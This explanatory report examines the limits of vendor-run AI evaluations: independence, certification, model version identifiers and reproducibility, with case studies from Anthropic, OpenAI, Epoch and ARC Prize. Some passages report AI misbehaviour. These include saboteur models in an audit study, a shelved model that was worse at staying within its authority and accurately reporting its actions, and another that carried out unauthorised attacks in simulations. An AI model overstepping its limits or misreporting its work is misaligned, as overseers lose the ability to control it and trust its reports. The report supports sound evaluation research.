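# Limits of vendor-run AI evaluations: independence, reproducibility and model version identifiers

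## Vendor-run tests, independent certification and model names

Companies that sell AI products also test them and publish many of the results. A company may report how often its chatbot answers medical questions correctly, how often it refuses dangerous requests, or how its scores compare with those of a rival's chatbot. A vendor-run evaluation is any test of an AI model or product that the selling company designs, runs or reports. Certification, by contrast, is a formal statement by an independent body that an identified product meets published criteria, and it depends on later checks to stay valid.

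Readers can easily take a published score for something close to a certificate. How much the two differ depends partly on who controlled the test and on whether the model name beside the score still refers to the system that produced it. A laboratory that tests a kettle can keep it and test it again next year. An outside tester of a commercial AI system usually keeps only the answers, because the system runs on the provider's computers and the provider can change it.

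### One test from start to finish

Most of the published results come from behavioural tests, in which a tester gives the system inputs and scores the outputs without examining its internals. For example, a company that sells a chat assistant might want to report how often the assistant tells people with emergency symptoms to call an ambulance.

Staff first write prompts, such as 200 messages from imagined users. They decide whether the symptoms match textbook descriptions or are partly hidden in a rambling complaint, whether everyone writes in English, and whether the chest pain comes up in the first message or after an hour of chat. A team that knows the assistant's weak spots can write prompts that target or avoid them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises outside reviewers to check whether a test measures the ability in question. Hacking exercises, for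 example, may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks.

Then staff choose the system and its settings. They can test the assistant in the app, as the public uses it, or send prompts to the underlying model through an API, the interface that other programs use. They can add a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's message) that tells it to take health complaints seriously. They decide which tools the model may use and how much reasoning it does before it answers. They may also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Outsiders do not always have the same controls. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers cannot set a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

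Staff run the test through a harness, which consists of the software, prompts, tools and limits the model works with. They decide how many times to run each prompt and how to handle time-outs and garbled replies. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its score varies by chance. If the assistant has an independent 0.9 probability of giving the right advice on each of the 200 prompts, it will get 180 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. Roughly 19 runs in 20 will score between 172 and 188. A company that runs the test five times and reports only the best result will publish a score of about 185 on average, with no change in the product.

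The company must then grade the answers. It could have nurses read them, or it could use a grader model, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Either way, the grader needs a rubric that specifies whether "see a doctor this week" counts as a pass. The Frontier Model Forum warns that scoring methods can carry biases that the original team did not notice, and that small changes in prompt wording can shift results.

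Last, the company decides what to publish, when, and in how much detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether a company softened or withheld bad news.

None of this requires bad faith, and a university team would face the same choices. But the vendor has a stake in the result and may control every step. It also has advantages. The Frontier Model Forum points out that internal teams know their systems deeply, and it treats outside assessment as a complement to their work. Both sources have an interest in the question. The Forum represents developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessment.

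### First, second and third parties

Engineers and regulators had terms for these relationships long before chatbots. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly publish them in *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000. The standard covers every kind of demonstration that something meets stated requirements, and it classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed.

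The provider's own work is first-party, so the emergency-symptoms test is first-party even if the company hires a consultancy to run it under the company's control. Second-party work is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that tries out the assistant before buying it. The standard also counts consumer organisations and regulators who apply consumer-protection law as second parties. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

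Writers on AI often use "third-party" more loosely, for any evaluator that neither makes nor sells the system. The Frontier Model Forum's account of third-party assessment even includes outside experts who add to a developer's capacity to do its internal assessments. ISO/IEC would class that work as first-party where the developer controls it, so an outside firm's name on a report does not show that the assessment was third-party in the ISO/IEC sense.

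ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory outside a vendor's control may still lack impartiality if it hopes for the vendor's next contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms that would stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. At present, they write, developers that grant access to non-public information usually do so under private contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts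 about the field's independence and the state of its science.

### What certification adds to a test result

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a test determines one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. It need not judge whether the object meets any requirements. If a test report does include such a verdict, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to certification and similar schemes, limits it to the items that the laboratory tested. A statement of conformity can cover the whole object, such as every unit of a product line. Before issuing one, someone must review the evidence and decide whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements. The vocabulary calls the statement a declaration if the provider issues it, and certification only if a third party does. An AI company that announces that its own assistant meets a safety standard has therefore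 made a declaration, however good its tests were.

Certification needs written criteria. A score of 180 out of 200 on the emergency test is neither a pass nor a failure until someone states how many misses are tolerable. The draft guide recommends stating requirements as outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances where they apply, in wording that different assessors will interpret the same way.

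The certificate must also identify exactly which product it covers. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17065:2012 Working Document* (2024), an accreditation body's checklist for assessing product certifiers, includes a question on whether the certifier keeps a record of each certified product, the client and the standard that the product met. Under another item, people who took part in the evaluation may neither review it nor decide on the certificate, even within an independent body.

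Some certificates expire on a set date. Others stay valid only under surveillance, which means repeating assessment activities. ISO/IEC links the need for surveillance to objects that can change significantly over time and to services supplied continuously, and an online AI product fits both descriptions. A certification scheme should also specify how much a product may change before it needs a new assessment. If the product stops meeting the requirements, the issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the PJLA checklist then requires the issuer to correct public information that still presents the product as certified. A score in a company's launch announcement has none of these controls. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they propose that findings lapse automatically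 once the key assumptions behind them fail.

Even a valid certificate provides only limited assurance. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any legal guarantee, and a product can fully meet a badly chosen criterion.

### Model, product and configuration

Identifying the object is simple for a kettle. With AI, people use one name for several different things.

A model is a trained set of weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds. One example is the model Anthropic serves under the name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. A product is what people use, and it combines one or more models with instructions, filters, tools and the software that routes each request. ChatGPT is a product, and two people using it on the same day can get different models. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, it offered the model to eligible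 paying users but not to those on the free plan. A statement such as "we tested ChatGPT in July 2026" therefore does not identify which model was tested.

A configuration is the exact combination of weights, system prompt, filters, tools, settings and serving software that produced an output. It can change without any visible sign to the customer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had been degrading the model's understanding of images. The bug was in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into something the model can process. The model's name remained gpt-6-sol. OpenAI recommended that customers who work with images rerun their evaluations. Any image test run on 23 September had measured a configuration that was replaced two days later.

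According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can. Safety classifiers are filters for harmful content, and sampling logic picks each word from the probabilities that the model computes. Updates to these parts occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under the same ID.

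### Aliases and dated snapshots

A version identifier is any string that a tester uses to record which model or product answered. An alias is an identifier that the provider may point to a newer model, while a dated snapshot is one that the provider says it has pinned to a single release. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a dated snapshot. If a test record gives only the alias, a later reader has to find out which snapshot it pointed to on the day of the test.

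An alias may not point to the newest release, so guessing which version it refers to is risky. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* model page lists a snapshot from 20 November 2024, but the alias gpt-4o points to the one from 6 August 2024.

The form of a model name can also mislead. Starting with the 4.6 generation, Anthropic dropped dates from its model IDs, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a pinned snapshot. By contrast, OpenAI released chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and updated it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI's description of it also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users by October. Testers could not pin a version, because the snapshot list on OpenAI's *chat-latest* page contained only chat-latest itself. The list on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page likewise contains a single undated name,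 gpt-6-astra. Both lists appear under the same sentence about locking in a specific version, so neither that sentence nor the form of the name is enough to show that a model will not change.

A date in a model's name helps, but it does not guarantee that the name will keep referring to the same configuration for as long as anyone relies on a claim about the model.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a test

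People use "reproducible" to mean different things. Repeating a test means running it again now, with the same prompts, settings and system, to see how much the score varies by chance. Reproducing it means following the same procedure later, often with a different team, to see whether the published result holds. Replicating it means investigating the same question with a different method, such as having nurses play patients in live conversations with the assistant. Usage varies. The Frontier Model Forum uses "replication testing" for re-running a developer's own evaluation, and puts the use of different methods under "robustness".

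The distinction matters when the results disagree. If the assistant scores 180 one morning and 174 the same afternoon, chance can explain the difference. If another team follows the published procedure a year later and gets 150, the gap is too large for chance alone. Unless the original testers recorded the configuration, the team cannot tell whether the weights or a filter changed or its own harness differed. If the nurses find that the assistant misses four emergencies in ten, the original score may still be a correct count of answers to easy prompts.

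Reproducing an evaluation requires the most detailed records. According to the Forum, it may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric, which is often hard to obtain. Some of it may be confidential. The model may also no longer be available; each Anthropic model ID, for example, has its own retirement schedule. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model so that its behaviour would not change after results were published.

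Four questions apply to any published result about a commercial AI system: who chose the test, who ran it, what exactly they tested, and whether anyone can run it again. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a university team can choose and run its own test but record only an alias for the model. A vendor can publish every prompt and name a dated snapshot after picking prompts that its product handles well.

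## Companies comparing their own models with rivals' models

When a company compares its own model with a rival's, it has to decide how to set up the rival's product, which it knows less well. Anthropic and OpenAI published several such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, in enough detail to trace how particular choices affected the results.

### Anthropic's test of political even-handedness

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether chatbots help people on the political left and right equally well. A good score had commercial value. Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" at the time.

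Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the Paired Prompts method. Each pair of prompts requests the same kind of help with opposing sides of one topic, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analytical questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. According to the test's documentation, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader could choose answer A as better, choose answer B as better, or rate the two as similarly helpful. Anthropic applied a threshold of 0.5 to the probability that the grader gave to "similarly helpful" to decide whether each pair counted as even-handed. The main score is the percentage of pairs that passed.

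| Model | Reasoning setting | System prompt | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Lowest available | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | On | Grok's own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Off | Claude.ai's | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Off | Claude.ai's | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Low | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Not stated | Llama's own | 66% |

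In its summary, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and performed similarly to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored higher than Sonnet 4.5, one of them by three points (97% to 94%). If the 1,350 pairs were independent, that gap would have a standard error of √((0.94 × 0.06 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 1,350), or about 0.8 percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce a three-point gap. Several pairs share each topic, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, Anthropic made a judgement about which gaps matter when it treated a three-point deficit as similar performance and a five-point lead as a difference. It published all six scores, so readers can judge the gaps for themselves.

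The system prompts are a bigger problem for the comparison. Anthropic ran both Claude models with the Claude.ai prompt, to which it had recently added instructions on political even-handedness. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt, because it used rivals' prompts only where they were public. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably influence even-handedness. Gemini came first, so a model can do well on this test without a system prompt, but the published results do not show how much of GPT-5's deficit came from the missing prompt. Anthropic also reran its own models with extended thinking on and found no significant improvement, but the post describes no matching check for the rivals.

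The post identifies the rivals by product name only, with no dated snapshots, so a later rerun may not reach the same models.

In other respects Anthropic made the test easy to examine. It released the prompts and the grader's instructions under a licence that allows reuse, so critics can check whether the topics are fair and run the prompts on newer models. An exact rerun is harder because the scoring uses the grader's internal probabilities, which Anthropic could read for Claude but not for GPT-5. Anyone without that access to Claude has to use the grader's answer of A, B or C instead, and may get somewhat different totals.

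Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected one of the secondary results, raising the reported share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. The correction moved Sonnet 4.5 from behind Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%) to ahead of both. The change log does not give the cause of the error.

### Claude as the grader

A grader model may prefer answers written the way it would write them. This bias, called self-preference, is a concern when Claude grades Claude. To address it, Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 grade answers to a subsample of 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of verdicts and with GPT-5 on 92%.

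These percentages look better than they are, because most pairs get the same verdict. Suppose two graders each call 90% of pairs even-handed but pick those pairs at random. They will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If graders would agree 82% of the time by chance, an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of about 0.56. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between its own two models. It argues that human agreement is the better yardstick, and that people agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. That is a fair defence of the graders' consistency, but it doesn't show that they were right, since two models can make the same mistake.

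Anthropic also compared the overall scores that the graders gave each model. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each correlation is based on only six points, one for each model tested. For the measure of opposing views, Anthropic had lowered Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5's results better, so some of the agreement on that measure comes from the adjustment.

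The choice of grader mattered most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one merely noted that the issue was complex, or when one side received a visibly stronger argument. Claude, as a grader, failed such pairs. Claude's standard seems closer to the test's stated purpose, but Anthropic also trains Claude to meet that standard.

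None of this isolates self-preference. To measure it, a tester would need human verdicts on the same answers and would compare each grader with the humans separately on answers from its own company's models and on answers from other companies' models. Self-preference would mean that Claude was more lenient than the humans only on Claude's answers. Anthropic's agreement figures can't show this because they pool the answers of all the models. Shared preferences would explain the closer agreement between the two Claude graders, but those preferences need not favour Claude's own answers.

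People may also see bias in answers that a grader model rates as unbiased. Harrison (2025) described research by Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics.

### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's post, describes a test that scored only OpenAI models. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering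 one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason.

GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking scored about 30% lower on bias than the older GPT-4o and o3. The models were less neutral on charged liberal prompts than on charged conservative ones. The post includes ten sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, but does not mention a release of the full set.

A comparison within one company avoids some of the problems in Anthropic's test. OpenAI knows how each of its models works and could apply the same procedure to old and new ones. But a buyer cannot use the result to judge whether GPT-5 is less biased than Claude. Readers cannot combine the two companies' tests either, because they define bias differently. Anthropic compared two answers, whereas OpenAI compared each answer with its written standard for model behaviour. A chatbot that volunteered the same centrist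 opinion to everyone could do well on Anthropic's test and lose points on OpenAI's. So GPT-5 could be the least biased model OpenAI had made and still come fifth of six in Anthropic's table. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentioned both results. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that a close reading of OpenAI's paper gives a different picture from the company's framing of objectivity.

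OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which outsiders cannot see. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political subjects, such as recipes and code, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, a rate just under 0.01% could still mean that almost a tenth of the political responses were biased.

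### The exchange of August 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried a different arrangement, in which each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. They did the work in June and July 2025, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that they published their findings simultaneously. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which then powered ChatGPT. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models but left out o3-pro because, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, the model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports".

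OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through a public API. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models more than the products customers used. OpenAI's access also depended on Anthropic's permission. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked that access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

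OpenAI's results were mixed. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret from a persistent user. The Claude models did best when a user pressed them to break the system prompt's instructions. OpenAI also ran the models 100 times on each of 13 simulated jobs designed to elicit deception or rule-breaking, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

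On factual questions without web access, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI models answered far more often and made more errors. On one of these tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so their ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose two models are right half the time when they answer, but one answers 90 questions out of 100 and the other answers 30. The first model leads 45 to 15 if only correct answers count, but trails −45 to −15 if each wrong answer also subtracts two points. OpenAI says it prefers a refusal to a wrong answer, but a company can honestly choose either scoring method.

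OpenAI warned readers against treating the results as an exact comparison, and its reasons are instructive:

- **Tests aimed at its own models.** People probing specific OpenAI models had found many of the prompts that set the user against the system prompt. OpenAI then replayed those prompts to Claude, which may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.
- **Grading errors.** In a test of 60 forbidden questions, each with about 20 variations, o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models. When staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from the automated grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. It made this mistake with every model, but more often with Claude.
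- **Missing features.** OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message", for which Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, adding the message back lifted o3 above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

The last of these choices put OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage. Using the same set-up for every model can look fair but still deprive one product of a feature that its customers would use.

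Anthropic's half of the exercise may similarly have disadvantaged OpenAI's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of that half, reports that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse. In one part of the work, an automated investigator ran 50 investigations of about 100 turns on each model. Claude models did much of the scoring and summarising. Most tests used text-based software that departed from OpenAI's recommended use of its API, which may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models.

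In an exchange like this, a company does not control which tests its models face. It also has a harder time hiding an unwelcome result, since a rival has a copy. Both companies published findings in which the other's models did better, which is evidence against simple bias. OpenAI also valued the scenarios its own team had not focused on, such as whistleblowing.

The exchange left other problems unsolved. A rival may be independent of the provider, but it is hardly impartial, because it can gain from a competitor's bad result or go easy in the hope of the same treatment. Each tester still used its own software and decided for itself what to look for. In another passage that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic wrote that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". The results also became dated quickly, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time they appeared on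 27 August.

### How the choice of test can tilt a comparison

Companies tend to measure what they have been working on. Anthropic had trained its models since early 2024 on traits related to political even-handedness, and then tested for it. OpenAI designed its political-bias evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it also gives the company's own model an advantage over any rival that pursued a different idea of neutrality.

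Repeated testing during training makes a pass less informative. nostalgebraist, a writer on the AI Alignment Forum, made this point about Claude 4's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). Anthropic had run the same tests on many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide it. nostalgebraist suspects that the company continues until enough tests pass and then releases that version. If so, the released model is bound to pass most of the tests, and its score is weak evidence about faults they miss.

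Choosing prompts because one model failed them biases a comparison against that model. Suppose models A and B each fail one prompt in ten, independently. A team tries 1,000 prompts on A and keeps the 100 that A fails. A fails all of those prompts and B fails about ten, although the two models are equally reliable. In practice, rival models share some weaknesses, which narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. OpenAI faced this problem when it tested Claude on the prompts its own models had handled worst.

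A more recent comparison, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), handles several of these difficulties better. It tested 14 models from six companies for harmful behaviour as agents in simulated workplaces. The team included staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the lead author did the work under an Anthropic fellowship. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified the outcomes, so Claude was not grading its own behaviour. The transcripts behind the results are public.

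Lynch and colleagues tell readers not to rank the models. They had refined one scenario against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found the version that makes it misbehave. They also ran each model just 20 times per scenario. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, by the method they use for their error bars. The error bars do not account for mistakes by the judge.

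Companies also change their tests between releases, which makes it harder to compare models over time. Anthropic used a manual version of Paired Prompts to report on political bias for each model starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, then switched to an automated version. OpenAI says it keeps making its safety tests harder so that no model gets a perfect score. Both companies had good reasons, but new scores can be compared with those of older models only if someone runs the older models on the new test too. OpenAI did so in its political-bias test.

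Companies sometimes revise their description of an evaluation without changing the scores. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its alignment section six days later to clarify which evaluations it had built after training and how another evaluation related to training. OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Readers of the original version had less information for judging whether training had, in effect, prepared the model for the evaluations.

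### The case for in-house testing

Despite these problems, a company can do things with its own models that outsiders cannot, such as deliberately building faulty ones to check whether its tests detect them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained models to sabotage Anthropic and then put them through the company's pre-release audit. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared two benign models. Tossing a coin for each of the five models would label them all correctly one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but rests on few cases. The saboteurs were also not trained to hide what they were doing, and a model that concealed its aims would be harder to catch.

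Companies can test their own models and act on the results before anyone else has access. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI's internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. While the model was still unreleased, OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

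A company can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of its authority and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

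Scrapping Astra 6.1 is better evidence of serious testing than a favourable score in a launch announcement, because the decision was commercially costly. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before OpenAI's developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But outsiders hear only about the releases that a company stops, so they cannot count how often it released a model despite a weak result.

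Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but objects that no private company should make it alone, given the financial rewards for having the best model. The same article also discusses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 while it works on the failings. Unless outside reviewers can see the company's evidence, the public will have to take OpenAI's word that it has fixed them.

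## Tested models that differed from the released ones: o3 and Llama 4 Maverick

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can check the scores it announced. In April 2025 they did this for OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and both released models scored well below the announced results. Each company had published a score for a different model from the one it released. Newer systems have long since overtaken both models, but the two cases are unusually well documented and show how such gaps arise.

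### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch keeps nearly all of them unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers in training. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, which software can check.

OpenAI demonstrated o3 on 20 December 2024, months before customers could use it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. Candid.Technology reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and more of it allows a model to reason for longer or attempt a problem several times.

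OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch published its own result of about 10%, which was lower than the figure people remembered from OpenAI's December results. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) took the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks closely. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* pointed out that the December results had also included a lower bound, which matched what Epoch found. The discrepancy therefore did not mean that OpenAI had invented its higher figure.

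Chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. If each problem is an independent trial, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points for OpenAI's score, 1.8 for Epoch's, and 3.7 for the difference between them. The gap is about four times the standard error of the difference.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible causes of the gap: a more powerful internal harness at OpenAI, more test-time compute, or the different set of problems. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could not say which mattered most. If Epoch's larger set still contained OpenAI's 180 problems, the change in problems can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 correct answers. If o3 had solved those 45 again and failed every added problem, it would have scored 45/290, or 15.5%.

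Epoch's harness also limited how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) a model could use on each problem. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly exceeding the old limit. The released o3 probably had a limit of about 100,000 tokens per problem, though nobody has published a test of how much this lowered its score.

The model had changed too. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the production version for cost, speed and real-world use.

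### The same model name on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI, tested both versions of o3 on the same semi-private puzzles from its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Its two sets of results can therefore be compared without a change of tester or questions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported that the o3 preview model scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, the released model returned only 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. It would have scored 60% if all seven had been right.

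OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 preview and the released o3 were different models. The preview handled only text, while the release also took images. OpenAI had tuned the release for chat and other products, and did not offer customers as much computation as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not train the release directly on that dataset. ARC Prize's results do not separate the effect of this training from the effects of computation and product tuning.

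The high reasoning setting might have come closer to the preview's conditions, but ARC Prize could not get a usable score from it. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the 63 missing answers as wrong would have lowered the score to about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles.

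ARC Prize now calls the December model "o3-preview", and the early scores remain valid for that model. Anyone who bought access to o3 in April because of those scores got a different model.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, the test on which it announced its record. Epoch did not disclose this when it introduced the test in November 2024. According to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day of the o3 demonstration, but did not yet explain what OpenAI could see. By 21 January 2025, Fortune (2025) was describing "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

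Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive only the problems from that set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share questions and answers with anyone else.

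Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know who was paying, although Epoch's agreement allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. In a reply under the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the institute should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors.

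OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. It could still have used them to choose between candidate models or harnesses without breaking that promise, but Epoch's account contains no evidence that it did. AiNews reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation.

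Epoch's later score of 10% did not settle the matter, because so much else had changed. A better check would compare one model's scores on the holdout set and on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The holdout set has 50 problems, so the score of a model that solves a quarter of them would have a standard error of about six percentage points. The check would show a large advantage but could easily miss a modest one.

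Epoch was more open about a later conflict of interest, when xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 in July 2025. It disclosed the payment with the results and said that it had not signed a non-disclosure agreement and would publish whatever it found.

### The benchmarks in late 2026

FrontierMath and the first ARC tests no longer distinguish between the best models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are 99% and 96%, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

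Neither of o3's FrontierMath scores is comparable with a score on the benchmark's second version, because both predate its corrections. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version followed on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

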